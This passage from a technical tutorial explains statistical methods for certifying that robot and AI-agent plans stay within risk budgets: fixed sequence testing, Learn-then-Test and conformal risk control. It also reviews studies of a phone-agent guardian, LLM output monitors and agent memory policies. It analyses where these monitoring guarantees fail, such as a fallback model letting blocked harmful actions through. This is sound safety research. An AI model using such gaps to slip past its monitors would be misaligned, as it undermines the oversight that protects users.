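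The procedure certifies any plan i whose p-value is at most its current share. It then removes that plan and updates the remaining plans:

delta_j ← delta_j + delta_i × g_ij

g_kj ← (g_kj + g_ki × g_ij) / (1 − g_ki × g_ik)

The second formula reconnects the graph so shares that would have passed through plan i can still reach the plans beyond it. Testing ends when no remaining plan has a small enough p-value.

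Before the procedure certifies its first unsafe plan, it has certified only safe ones. A plan's share never shrinks while the plan remains in the graph, so up to that point each unsafe plan's share is at most what it would have been if all the safe plans had passed. These maximum shares follow from the graph alone and add up to at most delta, so the Bonferroni argument applies to them and the procedure controls the error.

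A graph with no arrows gives Bonferroni. A chain gives fixed sequence testing if all of delta starts on the first plan and each plan's full share moves to the next once that plan is certified. The fallback procedure uses the same chain but starts every plan with delta/N. It certifies every plan that Bonferroni would, and sometimes more.

### Ten plans and 500 runs

Suppose the search has produced ten plans, labelled A to J from the lowest estimated risk to the highest. The faster plans are also the riskier ones. The operator replays the same 500 certification scenarios with each plan and gets these results:

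| Plan | Harms | P-value | Deliveries per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.0005 | 40 |
| B | 3 | 0.0098 | 42 |
| C | 2 | 0.0026 | 44 |
| D | 4 | 0.028 | 46 |
| E | 3 | 0.0098 | 48 |
| F | 4 | 0.028 | 50 |
| G | 7 | 0.22 | 52 |
| H | 6 | 0.13 | 54 |
| I | 11 | 0.70 | 56 |
| J | 14 | 0.92 | 58 |

Bonferroni compares each p-value with 0.005, which allows at most 2 harms per plan, and certifies A and C. Fixed sequence testing allows up to 4 harms per plan. It tests the plans in order from A to J, certifies A through F, and stops at G. The operator can then choose F, at 50 deliveries per hour, instead of C, at 44.

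The fallback procedure tests A at 0.005. When A passes, B's share rises to 0.01, which is just enough for B to pass, and C's rises to 0.015. D's share is then 0.02, but its p-value is 0.028, so it fails. E and F get only 0.005 each, which is too little for either to pass.

Other orders give different results:

| Order chosen in advance | Bonferroni | Fixed sequence | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest estimated risk first (A to J) | A, C | A, B, C, D, E, F | A, B, C |
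| The same, but with H in second place | A, C | A | A, C |
| Fastest first (J to A) | A, C | none | A, B, C |

One misplaced plan can reduce the number of plans that fixed sequence testing certifies from six to one. Fastest-first order certifies none, because J fails the first test and the procedure stops. An operator who wants a fast plan may be tempted to use that order. If the first plan is just over the budget, fixed sequence testing certifies nothing about 97 percent of the time, whereas Bonferroni would still have a 54 percent chance of certifying any given plan with a true risk of 0.5 percent. All three procedures keep the error rate at or below 5 percent in every order, so a bad order can reduce the number of certificates but does not make the remaining ones less reliable.

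Fixed sequence testing is the better choice when the search data clearly separate the safe plans from the rest. If their ranking of the plans is little better than a guess, Bonferroni or the fallback procedure is the safer choice.

### Using search data to set the order

The search usually produces risk estimates for every plan on the list, which can be used to order the plans for testing. A simple rule is to compute each plan's p-value on the search data and put the smallest first. The optimizer's curse makes these p-values unsuitable for certification, but the order only needs to be roughly right. The proof still applies because the order is fixed before certification begins and the search data are independent of the certification data.

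Plans with several risks are harder to put in order. A robot might have a 2 percent budget for collisions and a 10 percent budget for late deliveries. The null hypothesis for a plan is then that at least one risk exceeds its budget. Angelopoulos and colleagues compute a p-value for each risk and use the largest as the plan's p-value. If a plan exceeds its collision budget, the largest p-value can be below any threshold u only if the collision p-value is too, which has probability at most u. Checking a second risk therefore makes a plan harder to certify, but doesn't require a smaller error level.

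They also propose a way to learn an order for such cases, called split fixed sequence testing. It splits the calibration data in two, using one part to choose the order and the other to test. On the first part, it computes a p-value for each candidate on each risk. It then moves a target value beta from 0 to 1 in small steps. At each step, it finds the largest gap between beta and any of a candidate's p-values, and picks the candidate for which this gap is smallest. With repeats removed, the picks form a path that starts with candidates that look safe on every risk and moves towards ones that look equally doubtful on every risk. Fixed sequence testing then follows this path on the second part of the data. A planner that has kept its search data can use them for the first part and keep all the certification data for testing.

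Pareto testing, which Laufer-Goldshtein and colleagues introduced in 2023, also uses the data to decide which candidates to test. As Farzaneh and Simeone describe it, the method tests only candidates on the estimated Pareto frontier, using fixed sequence testing in an order derived from that frontier. A candidate is on the frontier if no other candidate is at least as good on every objective and strictly better on at least one. Suppose one plan has an estimated collision rate of 0.5 percent, 8 percent late deliveries and 50 deliveries per hour. A plan with estimates of 0.8 percent, 9 percent and 48 is worse on all three objectives, so the method doesn't test it. The guarantee holds only if the frontier comes from search data or from a separate part of the calibration data.

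### Experiments with thousands of candidates

Angelopoulos and colleagues tested LTT on a program that lists the objects in a photograph. The program includes an object if its score exceeds a threshold. They wanted at most 20 percent of the listed objects to be wrong on average, with an error level of 10 percent. They tested 1,001 thresholds on 4,000 calibration images, checked the result on 1,000 other images, and repeated this for 100 random splits. Fixed sequence testing certified much less cautious thresholds than Bonferroni.

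They also tried a more traditional approach, a single upper bound that holds for every threshold at once. It performed poorly and, in this task, stayed very conservative until there were around 100,000 calibration points. They argue that this is because such bounds correct for a large grid of values, most of which don't matter, while a well-designed test concentrates on the promising ones.

A harder experiment had two risks and about a million candidates. Each candidate was a pair of thresholds for an image classifier, one for rejecting unfamiliar images and one for deciding how many labels to list for the rest. The goal was to reject at most 5 percent of familiar images and to leave out the correct label for at most 1 percent of accepted images. With 1,001 values for each threshold, Bonferroni would have tested every pair at a level of about one in ten million. Graphical testing instead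 started with cautious pairs and passed the error level on to less cautious ones.

Each of 1,000 random splits used 8,000 images for calibration and 2,000 for checking. Graphical testing exceeded a risk limit in 10 percent of the splits, the error level the team had set. The classifiers it certified also rejected more than 99 percent of 10,000 images from a different collection. Because 2,000 images give only a rough estimate of a 1 percent risk, the match with 10 percent is less exact than it looks. The result is still good evidence that a test over a million candidates need not be overly conservative if it starts from well-chosen ones.

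### Certified policies for AI agents and filters

*When to Forget* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) applies LTT to AI agents that carry out long planning tasks, such as arranging a trip. As an agent works, its record of failed attempts grows, and its language model has to process the record again at every step. A policy decides whether to keep, compress or delete a block of failures. Deleting too much can make the agent repeat its mistakes, and the fallback is to keep everything.

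The team set a 20 percent limit on the share of tasks in which any edit reduced the agent's measured success, and another 20 percent limit on the share in which the edits saved no processing overall. As the theorem requires, they fixed the prediction models, candidate policies and testing order on development tasks before looking at any calibration results. They treated whole tasks as the independent units because decisions within a task can depend on each other.

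For an agent built on the language model Hunyuan-A13B, all five distinct candidates passed calibration on 30 tasks. The procedure selected the last one, which caused harm on none of the tasks and produced no savings on one, giving upper bounds of 11.6 percent on the rate of harm and 17.2 percent on the rate of no savings. On separate test tasks, it edited the record at 16 of 37 decision points. The agent succeeded 91.9 percent of the time, the same as with the full record, and processed 2.1 percent less text. An uncertified version of the same learned policy had identical totals, so in this case the certificate provided assurance without improving performance.

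Half of the 30 calibration tasks offered no opportunity to edit, and Chen and colleagues counted these as tasks without harm. The certificate therefore covers the average risk over all tasks and is much weaker evidence about the risk on tasks where the policy can act. With only the other 15 tasks, even a perfect record would have given a p-value of 0.8^15, or 3.5 percent, which is above the 2.5 percent level the team used for each risk.

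That level was stricter than necessary. The team divided a 5 percent error level between the two risks, but each test could have used the full 5 percent because a policy had to pass both. Two failures in 30 tasks would then have been acceptable for each risk, instead of one. Their rule also returned the last policy to pass. Under the theorem, they could have chosen any of the five, including the second, which saved about 17 percent more text than the selected policy on the calibration tasks.

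*Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* applies fixed sequence testing to simpler action policies, such as whether to allow or block a message. A model gives each message a harm score, and the policy allows messages that score below a threshold. The risk is the share of allowed messages that are harmful. The study also covers filters that discard irrelevant documents. It compares ways of choosing thresholds in 282 settings, using 47 model-dataset pairs, each at six risk budgets from 5 to 50 percent.

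Choosing the most useful threshold whose measured calibration risk was within budget produced 209 policies, and 108 of them exceeded the budget on test data. LTT, with an error level of 10 percent, produced 153 policies, and 12 of them exceeded the budget, but it certified nothing in the other 129 settings. At the 5 percent budget, LTT certified only 10 policies out of a possible 47, although none of those exceeded the budget on test data. The 12 failures out of 153 do not directly measure the error level, because many settings shared the same data and the test results were estimates.

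The candidates in this study were not fixed quite as strictly as the theorem requires. The thresholds and their order came from separate data, but the procedure then dropped thresholds that could not be certified because they allowed too few calibration messages. Without that step, fixed sequence testing would often have stopped at the first, most cautious threshold for lack of data. The step counts the messages below each threshold but ignores whether they are harmful, so any effect on the error rate is probably small. But it makes the starting point of the sequence depend on the calibration data, which the theorem for a fixed list does not cover. Using the separate data to decide which thresholds to drop would have avoided the problem.

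### The list and its order must not depend on the certification data

The proof for fixed sequence testing requires that the certification data not affect which unsafe plan comes first in the order. If the operator sorts the plans by their certification p-values, which plan comes first depends on luck. With ten plans just over the budget, each with its own 500 runs, this raises the chance of a false certificate from 2.8 percent to about 25 percent, the same as with no correction for testing several plans.

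Bonferroni does not need the plans to be in any order, but the list must be fixed before anyone sees the results. In the example with ten plans, an operator who removed the five worst plans after seeing the results could divide the error level by five instead of ten. That would allow 3 harms and add B and E to the certified set, even though the five removed plans were also tested and could have passed. Adding a plan afterwards is a more serious problem. If an engineer writes a plan K after studying the runs in which G and H caused harm, K is tuned on the certification data, and dividing the error level by eleven does not correct for this.

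## Setting a plan's level of caution with conformal risk control

Many plans include a way to stop. For example, a warehouse robot might repeatedly compute a risk score between 0 and 1 and switch to a safe fallback, such as parking and calling a person, when the score gets too high. Suppose the search has fixed everything except the threshold at which the robot switches. The operator could treat each threshold as a separate plan and use Learn-then-Test. Conformal risk control (CRC) instead picks one threshold directly, using the fact that these plans differ only in how cautious they are.

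*Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) builds on conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and collaborators began developing in the late 1990s. Conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90 percent. CRC extends this from missed answers to any loss that has an upper limit and never rises as caution increases. It guarantees that the expected (average) loss on the next run is within budget.

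### Why handing over earlier cannot add harm

Let c be the caution parameter, between 0 and 1. The robot hands over as soon as its risk score reaches 1 − c, so it stops at a score of 0.9 if c is 0.1, and at 0.6 if c is 0.4. If c is 1, it hands over before it moves.

The loss L(c) is 1 if harm occurs while the plan is acting, and 0 otherwise. On the same delivery, the robot behaves identically under c = 0.1 and c = 0.4 until the first handover, and it never hands over later under c = 0.4, the more cautious setting. Any harm before the earlier handover therefore occurs under both settings. Raising c can prevent a harm but cannot add one, so the loss is monotone.

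This holds only because the loss excludes whatever happens after the handover. If the robot parks in a doorway and a forklift hits it, the collision does not count. Counting such harms can make the loss non-monotone, and CRC's guarantee can then fail.

The operator also needs to replay each scenario only once, running the plan in a simulator without handovers and recording the highest risk score up to the first harm. If that score was 0.7, every c of 0.3 or above would have prevented the harm.

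A caution parameter can be something other than a stopping threshold. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) uses data from an established safe policy to calibrate how aggressively a new, untested policy may act.

### The selection rule

Let L_1(c), ..., L_n(c) be the losses on n calibration runs at setting c, and let B be the largest possible loss. CRC chooses the smallest c for which

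(L_1(c) + ... + L_n(c) + B) / (n + 1) ≤ alpha.

Conformal risk control (CRC) adds one imaginary run with the worst possible loss, B, to the n calibration runs, then picks the least cautious setting c whose average loss is within budget. This average is n/(n + 1) × R(c) + B/(n + 1), where R(c) is the average loss on the calibration runs alone. If no setting qualifies, CRC uses the most cautious one.

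With 499 calibration runs, yes-or-no harm and a 2 percent budget, the number of harms plus 1 can be at most 10. CRC therefore chooses the lowest c that keeps harms in the calibration runs to 9 or fewer.

Graded losses work the same way. With the earlier scores of 1 for an injury and 0.2 for a scraped shelf, the calibration losses can add up to at most 9. If the team scores an injury as 5 instead, B rises to 5 and the losses can add up to at most 5, because the imaginary run uses 5 of the 10 allowed. The method only works for losses that have an upper limit.

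CRC can also control several risks at once. Suppose the robot has a 2 percent budget for collisions and a 5 percent budget for dropped parcels. The operator computes a setting for each risk and uses the more cautious one. Because both losses are monotone, each expected loss stays within its budget, and the operator does not need to correct for multiple testing.

### The proof

The theorem requires that the calibration runs and the next run are exchangeable, that the loss is monotone and at most B, and that the loss at the most cautious setting is at most alpha on every run. It also has a technical condition on how the loss jumps, which holds here because the robot hands over as soon as the score reaches the threshold. Under these conditions, the expected loss on the next run at ĉ, the setting CRC chooses, is at most alpha.

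The proof compares ĉ with the setting an operator would choose if the next run's losses were already known:

1. Let c′ be the smallest setting at which the average loss over all n + 1 runs, including the next one, is at most alpha. The operator cannot compute c′, but it exists because the most cautious setting always qualifies.
2. The next run's loss is at most B. If a setting meets the budget with B in place of that loss, it also meets the budget with the real loss, so ĉ is at least as cautious as c′. This is also true if CRC has to use the most cautious setting.
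3. Because the loss is monotone, the next run's loss at ĉ is no larger than its loss at c′.
4. Reordering the n + 1 runs does not change c′. Since the runs are exchangeable, the next run is equally likely to be any of them, so its expected loss at c′ is the average of the n + 1 losses, which is at most alpha.
5. By step 3, the expected loss at ĉ is also at most alpha.

Step 2 depends on the extra B/(n + 1). Suppose an operator with 500 runs left it out and accepted any setting with a measured harm rate of 2 percent or less. That rule would allow 10 harms, and the true risk could average 11/501, or about 2.2 percent. The error is much larger with little data. After 10 harm-free runs, the true risk could average as much as 1 in 11.

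Steps 1 and 2 also need the safe endpoint. The robot has one, since a robot that never starts a delivery does no harm while the plan is acting. An aircraft in flight has no such setting, and the theorem does not apply if even its most cautious option sometimes fails.

### How much of the budget CRC uses

A rule that always parked the robot would also meet the guarantee, so *Conformal Risk Control* proves a lower limit on the expected loss as well. If the runs are independent and their losses are non-negative and not likely to jump at any particular level of caution, the expected loss is at least alpha − 2B/(n + 1). With 499 runs and a 2 percent budget, it lies between 1.6 and 2 percent. One B/(n + 1) comes from the imaginary run, and the other from the largest jump that a single run can cause in the average.

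For yes-or-no harm, the gap is at most 1/(n + 1), or 0.2 percentage points here. The lower limit does not hold for a robot with only three caution settings, because the least cautious acceptable setting may be far below budget. It also does not hold for a plan that is well within budget without any handovers.

In experiments by Angelopoulos and colleagues, the average loss was close to the target. One task was to mark the pixels of polyps in medical images, where the loss was the share of polyp pixels missed and the target was 10 percent. Over 1,000 random splits with 1,000 calibration images each, the loss averaged 9.87 percent. In another task, with 4,000 calibration photographs and the same target, it averaged 9.96 percent. The loss varied between splits, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points for the polyps and 0.52 for the photographs, partly because the images used for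 checking were also a limited sample.

### Nine harms or four

An operator who wants the high-probability guarantee can apply the exact binomial test to the same 499 runs. Because the number of harms can only rise as caution falls, fixed sequence testing from the most cautious setting selects the least cautious one with at most 4 harms, compared with at most 9 under CRC.

The difference comes from the kind of guarantee. Each calibration run that ended in harm has a lowest c that would have prevented it. Since CRC allows 9 harms, ĉ is the tenth highest of these values. The true risk at ĉ is the share of future runs that would need a higher c. If the scores are continuous and the runs independent, this share follows a Beta(10, 490) distribution, whatever the distribution of the scores. This also assumes that the plan would far exceed its budget without handovers. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates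 (2026) prove the matching result for conformal prediction in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*.

A Beta(10, 490) distribution has a mean of 2 percent, so the average guarantee holds with no margin. But the true risk exceeds 2 percent in about 46 percent of calibration draws, and it lies between 1.1 and 3.1 percent in nine draws out of ten. If the operator allows only 4 harms, the distribution is Beta(5, 495), which has a mean of 1 percent and exceeds 2 percent in about 2.8 percent of draws. Under this stronger guarantee, the robot hands over more often and uses, on average, only half of its risk budget.

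For a 2 percent budget and a 5 percent error level, the comparison changes with the number of runs as follows:

| Calibration runs | Harms CRC accepts | Harms the exact test accepts | Chance that CRC's setting exceeds 2% | True risk that CRC's setting exceeds in 1 draw out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 49 | 0 | none possible | 37% | 5.9% |
| 499 | 9 | 4 | 46% | 3.1% |
| 4,999 | 99 | 83 | 49% | 2.3% |

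More data reduce the size of the overshoot but not its frequency. CRC targets an average risk equal to the budget, so the true risk exceeds the budget in nearly half of all draws, however many runs there are. The table also shows that CRC is attractive when data are scarce, because it can allow the plan to act after 49 harm-free runs, whereas the exact test needs 149.

An operator can turn CRC into a high-probability method by giving it a smaller budget. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates describe how to use the Beta distribution to calculate how much smaller. With 499 runs, CRC with a budget of 1 percent allows 4 harms, the same number as the exact test with a budget of 2 percent. This conversion requires independent runs. If all the runs share an unknown traffic level drawn at random, they are exchangeable, so the average guarantee still holds, but the true risk can vary far more than the Beta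 distribution implies.

*Conformal Prediction as Bayesian Quadrature* (Snell and Griffiths, 2025) derives both kinds of rule from one calculation, which also works for graded losses. As *Weighted Bayesian Conformal Prediction* (2026) summarises it, the method sorts the calibration losses, adds B as one more loss, and takes a weighted average, with the weights drawn uniformly at random from all sets of n + 1 weights that add up to 1. This gives a probability distribution for an upper bound on the expected loss. Requiring the mean of this distribution to be within budget gives CRC, while requiring 95 percent of it to be within budget gives a stricter rule. In 499 runs, 54 percent of the distribution lies below 2 percent if there were 9 harms, and 97 percent does if there were 4.

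### Many calibrations or one

Suppose 200 warehouses each calibrate their own robots on their own 499 runs, and then all make the same number of deliveries. If conditions do not change after calibration, about 90 will exceed the 2 percent budget. The harm rate across all 200 will still be close to 2 percent, because the cautious sites offset the others. An insurer covering all 200 can reasonably rely on this average guarantee, but workers at a site that exceeds the budget get no benefit from the caution elsewhere.

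Now suppose a manufacturer calibrates once and builds the threshold permanently into robots that will make a million deliveries. The budget for those deliveries is 20,000 harms. There is a 46 percent chance that the expected number is higher, and a 5 percent chance that it is above 31,000. The manufacturer cannot change the threshold later, so the high-probability guarantee suits this case better.

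*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) compares the two approaches on monitors for language models. A separate model scores the output as it appears, and the monitor raises an alarm the first time the score falls below a threshold. The threshold is set to limit the share of safe outputs that trigger an alarm. On mathematics problems, both versions kept their guarantees, and the CRC version caught more of the wrong answers because its threshold was less conservative. Schirmer and colleagues suggest that the high-probability version may be preferable when a single violation would have serious consequences and there are enough calibration data.

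### CORA: stopping a phone agent before it acts

*CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) applies CRC to AI agents that operate a phone by tapping, typing and swiping. Before each step, a model called the Guardian scores the risk of the proposed action. If the score is at or below a threshold, the phone carries out the action. Otherwise a second model, the Diagnostician, recommends aborting, asking the user to confirm, or reconsidering.

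The loss is 1 if a step is harmful and the phone carries it out, and 0 otherwise. Lowering the threshold can only block more steps, so the loss is monotone in the threshold, and it is 0 when every step is blocked. CRC picks the highest threshold that keeps the corrected average loss within budget.

With a 5 percent risk limit, CRC set the threshold at 0.952. On 1,075 held-out steps, the phone carried out 89.95 percent of the proposed actions, and 2.42 percent of all steps were both harmful and carried out. With fixed thresholds between 0.5 and 0.9, the harm rate was lower, at 0.56 to 1.86 percent, but the phone carried out only 85.77 to 89.02 percent of the actions.

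The measured harm rate was less than half the budget, although with CRC it should be close to the budget when scores are continuous. On these 1,075 steps, the rule would have allowed up to 52 harmful actions, and the chosen threshold allowed 26. Many steps may have had tied scores, or the data used to set the threshold may have contained more harm than the test data.

Another experiment compared the Diagnostician with a simple rule-based substitute. At the same threshold, the version with the Diagnostician had a harm rate of 5.67 percent, above the 5 percent budget, and carried out 93.30 percent of actions. Compared with the earlier result, it carried out 36 more actions in total and 35 more harmful ones. The Diagnostician may have let some blocked actions go ahead, nearly all of them harmful. If so, the CRC guarantee did not cover those harms, because the loss assumed that a blocked action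 stays blocked. To cover them, the calibration would have to include whatever the fallback lets through. However, a rate of 5.67 percent on one sample does not by itself prove that the average exceeds 5 percent.

CORA also uses individual steps as its calibration runs, and steps within one task depend on each other. Feng and colleagues keep each task's steps together when they split the data, which prevents leaks between the sets. But a new task's first step is not exchangeable with a calibration set of clusters of related steps, so the theorem applies only approximately.

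### NL2RCtrl: issuing a controller or abstaining

*NL2RCtrl* (Bayat and Jungers, 2026) applies CRC to a system that turns a plain-language instruction into a controller, the program that steers a vehicle. A language model translates each instruction into formal logic ten times. The system groups translations that mean the same thing, ranks the groups by size, and builds a controller that satisfies the top k groups at once. If it cannot build one, it abstains.

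Increasing the caution parameter k adds requirements, which makes the controller more likely to satisfy what the user meant but may make the requirements impossible to meet together. The loss is 1 if the system issues a controller and the combined requirements do not guarantee the intended requirement. To keep this loss monotone, once the system fails to build a controller at some k, it also abstains at every larger k. At the safe endpoint, the system always abstains.

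Bayat and Jungers handle related examples more carefully than CORA does. Their data contains several instructions that express the same intended requirement, so they average the loss over those instructions and count each requirement as one calibration run. They calibrated on 300 requirements and tested on 826 others.

With a 15 percent budget, CRC chose k = 3. The system issued a controller for 84.55 percent of the test instructions, and for 13.49 percent it issued one that counted as wrong. Using a single translation without calibration produced wrong controllers for 22.68 percent. With a 10 percent budget, CRC abstained on every instruction. Combining all ten translations helped too little. The combined requirements could be met together and guaranteed the intended requirement for 72.61 percent of instructions with one group, and for only 82.22 percent with all ten translations.

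### Harm per run and harm per action

The 13.49 percent counts wrong controllers as a share of all instructions, including those on which the system abstained. This is a joint rate, the probability that the system acts and is wrong. Someone who has just received a controller is more likely to want the conditional rate, the probability that it is wrong given that the system issued one. The two are related by

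P(wrong | acts) = P(acts and wrong) / P(acts).

For NL2RCtrl this gives 13.49/84.55, or about 16 percent, which is above the 15 percent budget. Bayat and Jungers state explicitly that their guarantee covers only the joint rate. The same calculation for their other budgets and for CORA's first result gives:

| System | Budget | Acts | Acts and is wrong or harmful | Wrong or harmful among actions |
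|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORA | 5% | 89.95% | 2.42% | 2.7% |
| NL2RCtrl | 15% | 84.55% | 13.49% | 16.0% |
| NL2RCtrl | 20% | 86.33% | 16.40% | 19.0% |
| NL2RCtrl | 25% | 89.54% | 22.89% | 25.6% |

These systems act most of the time, so the two rates are close, but they can be far apart for a plan that usually hands over. If a robot has a joint harm rate of 2 percent and completes only a tenth of its deliveries itself, a fifth of the deliveries it completes could involve harm. If it completes only 2 percent of its deliveries, every one it completes could involve harm.

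With a 1 percent budget, Feng and colleagues' theorem limits harmful actions to 1 percent of all proposed steps. They write that the budget keeps harmful actions to 1 percent of autonomous actions on average, which conflates the two rates. If the phone carried out half of the proposed steps, as many as 2 percent of its actions could be harmful. Their evaluation defines and reports the two rates separately.

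The joint rate is the right measure of the total harm a plan causes across all the work it receives. A user deciding whether to trust a particular action needs the conditional rate, but CRC cannot simply use this rate as its loss because it can rise with caution. Suppose a robot completes 100 deliveries and 2 of them end in harm. If a more cautious setting stops 50 of the harmless deliveries and neither of the harmful ones, the harm rate among completed deliveries rises from 2 to 4 percent. Learn-then-Test can control the conditional rate because it does not require risk to fall as caution rises.

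## Choosing among plans when more caution does not always mean less harm

Conformal risk control (CRC) suits a robot's handover threshold because a more cautious setting never adds harm on any run. Many sets of plans cannot be ordered this way. A planner may propose a hundred routes through a warehouse, and a slower route can avoid one collision but cause another. An operator could still number the routes from fastest to slowest, treat the number as a caution parameter and use CRC to choose one. The formula would still select a route, but CRC's guarantee would not apply, and the selection bias would return.

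The proof uses monotonicity to conclude that a more cautious choice does no more harm on the next run. That step fails when the settings are unrelated routes, because a route's place on the list doesn't indicate how much harm it does.

### A hundred unsafe plans and one safe fallback

Suppose a list holds m plans, each with a true risk p above the budget, followed by a fallback that never does harm, such as leaving the robot parked. The plans fail independently. CRC goes down the list and picks the first plan whose number of harms in n calibration runs, plus 1, is at most alpha × (n + 1). Let q be the chance that a given unsafe plan passes this check.

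CRC reaches the fallback only if all m unsafe plans fail the check, which has probability (1 − q)^m. Otherwise it picks an unsafe plan, and the next run, which is independent of the calibration runs, ends in harm with probability p. The expected harm is therefore

p × (1 − (1 − q)^m).

With 99 runs and a 2 percent budget, a plan passes if it causes at most one harm. For a plan with a true risk of 5 percent,

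q = 0.95^99 + 99 × 0.05 × 0.95^98 ≈ 3.9 percent.

If the list has 100 such plans, at least one passes about 98 percent of the time. The expected harm is then 4.9 percent, more than twice the budget and almost as high as if the operator had picked a plan without testing any.

Angelopoulos and colleagues included this counterexample in the paper that introduced CRC. With p close to 1 and enough plans, the expected loss comes as close as one likes to the largest possible loss. More data help, however. Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*, show that the number of runs has to grow only with the logarithm of the number of plans. The formula gives these values for the expected harm:

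| Unsafe plans | 5% true risk, 99 runs | 5% true risk, 499 runs | 3% true risk, 499 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | under 0.01% | 0.2% |
| 10 | 1.6% | under 0.01% | 1.5% |
| 100 | 4.9% | 0.09% | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 5.0% | 0.8% | 3.0% |

With 499 runs, the expected harm rises above 2 percent when there are about 2,900 plans with 5 percent risk each, or only 16 plans with 3 percent risk each. Extra runs rule out the very bad plans first and leave the ones just over the budget. Adding plans raises the expected harm less when the plans fail on the same runs, which also weakens the optimizer's curse.

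### Counting the worst harm at any more cautious setting

The simplest repair changes the loss so that it becomes monotone. For each run, the operator replaces the loss at setting c by the largest loss at c or any more cautious setting:

L̃(c) = max over c′ ≥ c of L(c′).

The new loss L̃ never rises with caution and is never smaller than the real loss. If CRC keeps the expected value of L̃ within budget, the real expected loss is within budget too. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove this under the usual CRC conditions, without requiring the real loss to be monotone. In the counterexample with 100 plans, the expected harm drops from 4.9 percent to about 0.2 percent, because CRC can now pick an unsafe plan only if the plan next to the fallback passes.

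The modified loss can count harms against a setting that did not cause them. Suppose the team calibrating the handover threshold counts collisions that happen after the robot has parked. On one delivery, the robot gets through a doorway safely at c = 0.2, but at c = 0.3 it parks in the doorway and a forklift hits it. The modified loss counts that delivery as a harm at c = 0.2 as well. If the robot causes harm in 5 of 499 runs at c = 0.2, and more cautious settings cause harm in 3 of the other runs, the count is 8 and the setting still passes, since the limit under CRC is 9. If more cautious settings caused harm in 6 of the other runs, the count would be 11 and the setting would fail.

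Using the modified loss is reasonable when more caution only occasionally backfires. When the plans are unrelated, it can rule out most of them, even if they are all good. Suppose each of 100 plans has a true risk of 0.1 percent, a twentieth of the 2 percent budget, and they fail independently. The modified loss of the least cautious plan is 1 whenever any of the 100 does harm, which happens in 9.5 percent of runs. Only the 20 plans nearest the fallback have an expected modified loss below 2 percent.

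### Searching from the safe end

A milder version takes the maximum of the average loss instead of each run's loss. The operator starts at the most cautious setting, moves towards bolder ones, and stops before the first setting whose corrected average exceeds the budget. This avoids adding together harms that occur on different runs at different settings.

Angelopoulos and colleagues proved that this method controls the expected loss in the limit of infinitely many runs, and left open whether it does so with a finite number. Prinster and colleagues, who call it generalized CRC, answered the question with a small counterexample. Take a budget of two thirds, losses between 0 and 1, and three runs with these losses:

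| Run | Boldest setting | Second | Third | Safe setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Two of the three runs, chosen at random, are used for calibration, and the third is the next run. A setting passes if the two calibration losses add up to at most 1. If A is the next run, every setting passes, so the method picks the boldest, where A's loss is 1. If B is next, it stops at the second setting, where B's loss is 1. If C is next, it stops at the third, where C's loss is 1. The expected loss is therefore 1, which exceeds the budget of two thirds.

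The method fails here because swapping one calibration run for another changes the chosen setting, always to the worst one for the run left out. Prinster and colleagues prove that the expected loss is at most alpha + Kε if two further conditions hold: the loss on any run changes by at most K times the change in the setting, and replacing one run moves the chosen setting by at most ε on average. A yes-or-no harm jumps from 0 to 1 at some setting, so no finite K exists and the bound does not apply.

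A test of generalized CRC used answers to medical questions from GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older language model, split into separate claims. A filter removed claims with confidence scores below a threshold, and the loss was the share of the remaining claims that were false. A stricter threshold can raise this share by removing true claims. Over 25 random splits of the data, generalized CRC kept the average share of false claims at or below every target level. It also retained at least as many true claims as either CRC with the modified loss for each run or Learn-then-Test (LTT), which offers the stricter high-probability guarantee. The loss in this test also jumps whenever a claim crosses the threshold, so the result is experimental evidence and does not follow from the theorem.

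### Correcting for the number of settings

Aldirawi and colleagues leave the loss and the CRC rule as they are and calculate how far the expected loss can exceed the budget. For m settings, n independent runs and losses between 0 and B, they prove that it is at most alpha + D(m, n), where

D(m, n) = B × √(ln(2m) / (2n)) + B / (2√(2n × ln(2m))).

To bring the expected loss back within alpha, the operator runs CRC with the smaller budget alpha − D(m, n).

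The proof looks at the largest gap Δ between measured and true risk across all m settings. Any setting that passes has a measured risk of at most alpha, so its true risk is at most alpha + Δ. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of a large gap at one setting, and adding up these chances over the m settings gives

P(Δ ≥ t) ≤ 2m × exp(−2n × t² / B²).

When t is below the first term of D, the right side is above 1 and the bound is uninformative. The right side reaches 1 when t equals that term and then falls quickly, so the area under the remaining tail is at most the second term of D. The average of Δ is therefore at most D.

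The argument uses only the fact that the chosen setting passed, so it also covers an operator who picks the fastest passing plan. It requires less of the fallback than ordinary CRC does, because the fallback may do harm on some runs as long as its true risk is within the reduced budget. An aircraft's most cautious option could qualify even though it sometimes fails.

For a 2 percent budget, the correction is severe. With 100 settings and 10,000 runs, D is 1.78 percent, which leaves a budget of about 0.22 percent, so a plan passes with at most 20 harms instead of 199 without the correction. With fewer than about 7,900 runs, D is larger than the whole budget and the method cannot be used. Reducing D to 1 percent takes almost 32,000 runs. The number of settings matters much less. With 10,000 runs, doubling it to 200 raises D only from 1.78 to 1.92 percent.

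Aldirawi and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound. For any budget, uncorrected CRC can exceed it by at least a constant times √(ln(m)/n), provided that n is large enough and ln(m) is at most n. Their construction resembles the counterexample above, but places the unsafe plans only slightly over the budget, where they are hard to detect. No general bound on the excess for uncorrected CRC can therefore shrink faster than this rate, though a different rule might do better.

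The match is in rate, not size. Suppose 99 plans have a true risk of 2.3 percent, the fallback has a risk of exactly 2 percent, and the plans fail independently. With 10,000 runs, CRC's expected harm is about 2.26 percent, an excess of 0.26 percentage points, while D allows for an excess of 1.78 points. Much of the difference comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which treats a harm that happens in 2 percent of runs as if it varied as much as a coin toss.

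A refined correction replaces D with

σ × √(2 ln(2m) / n) + B × ln(2m) / (3n),

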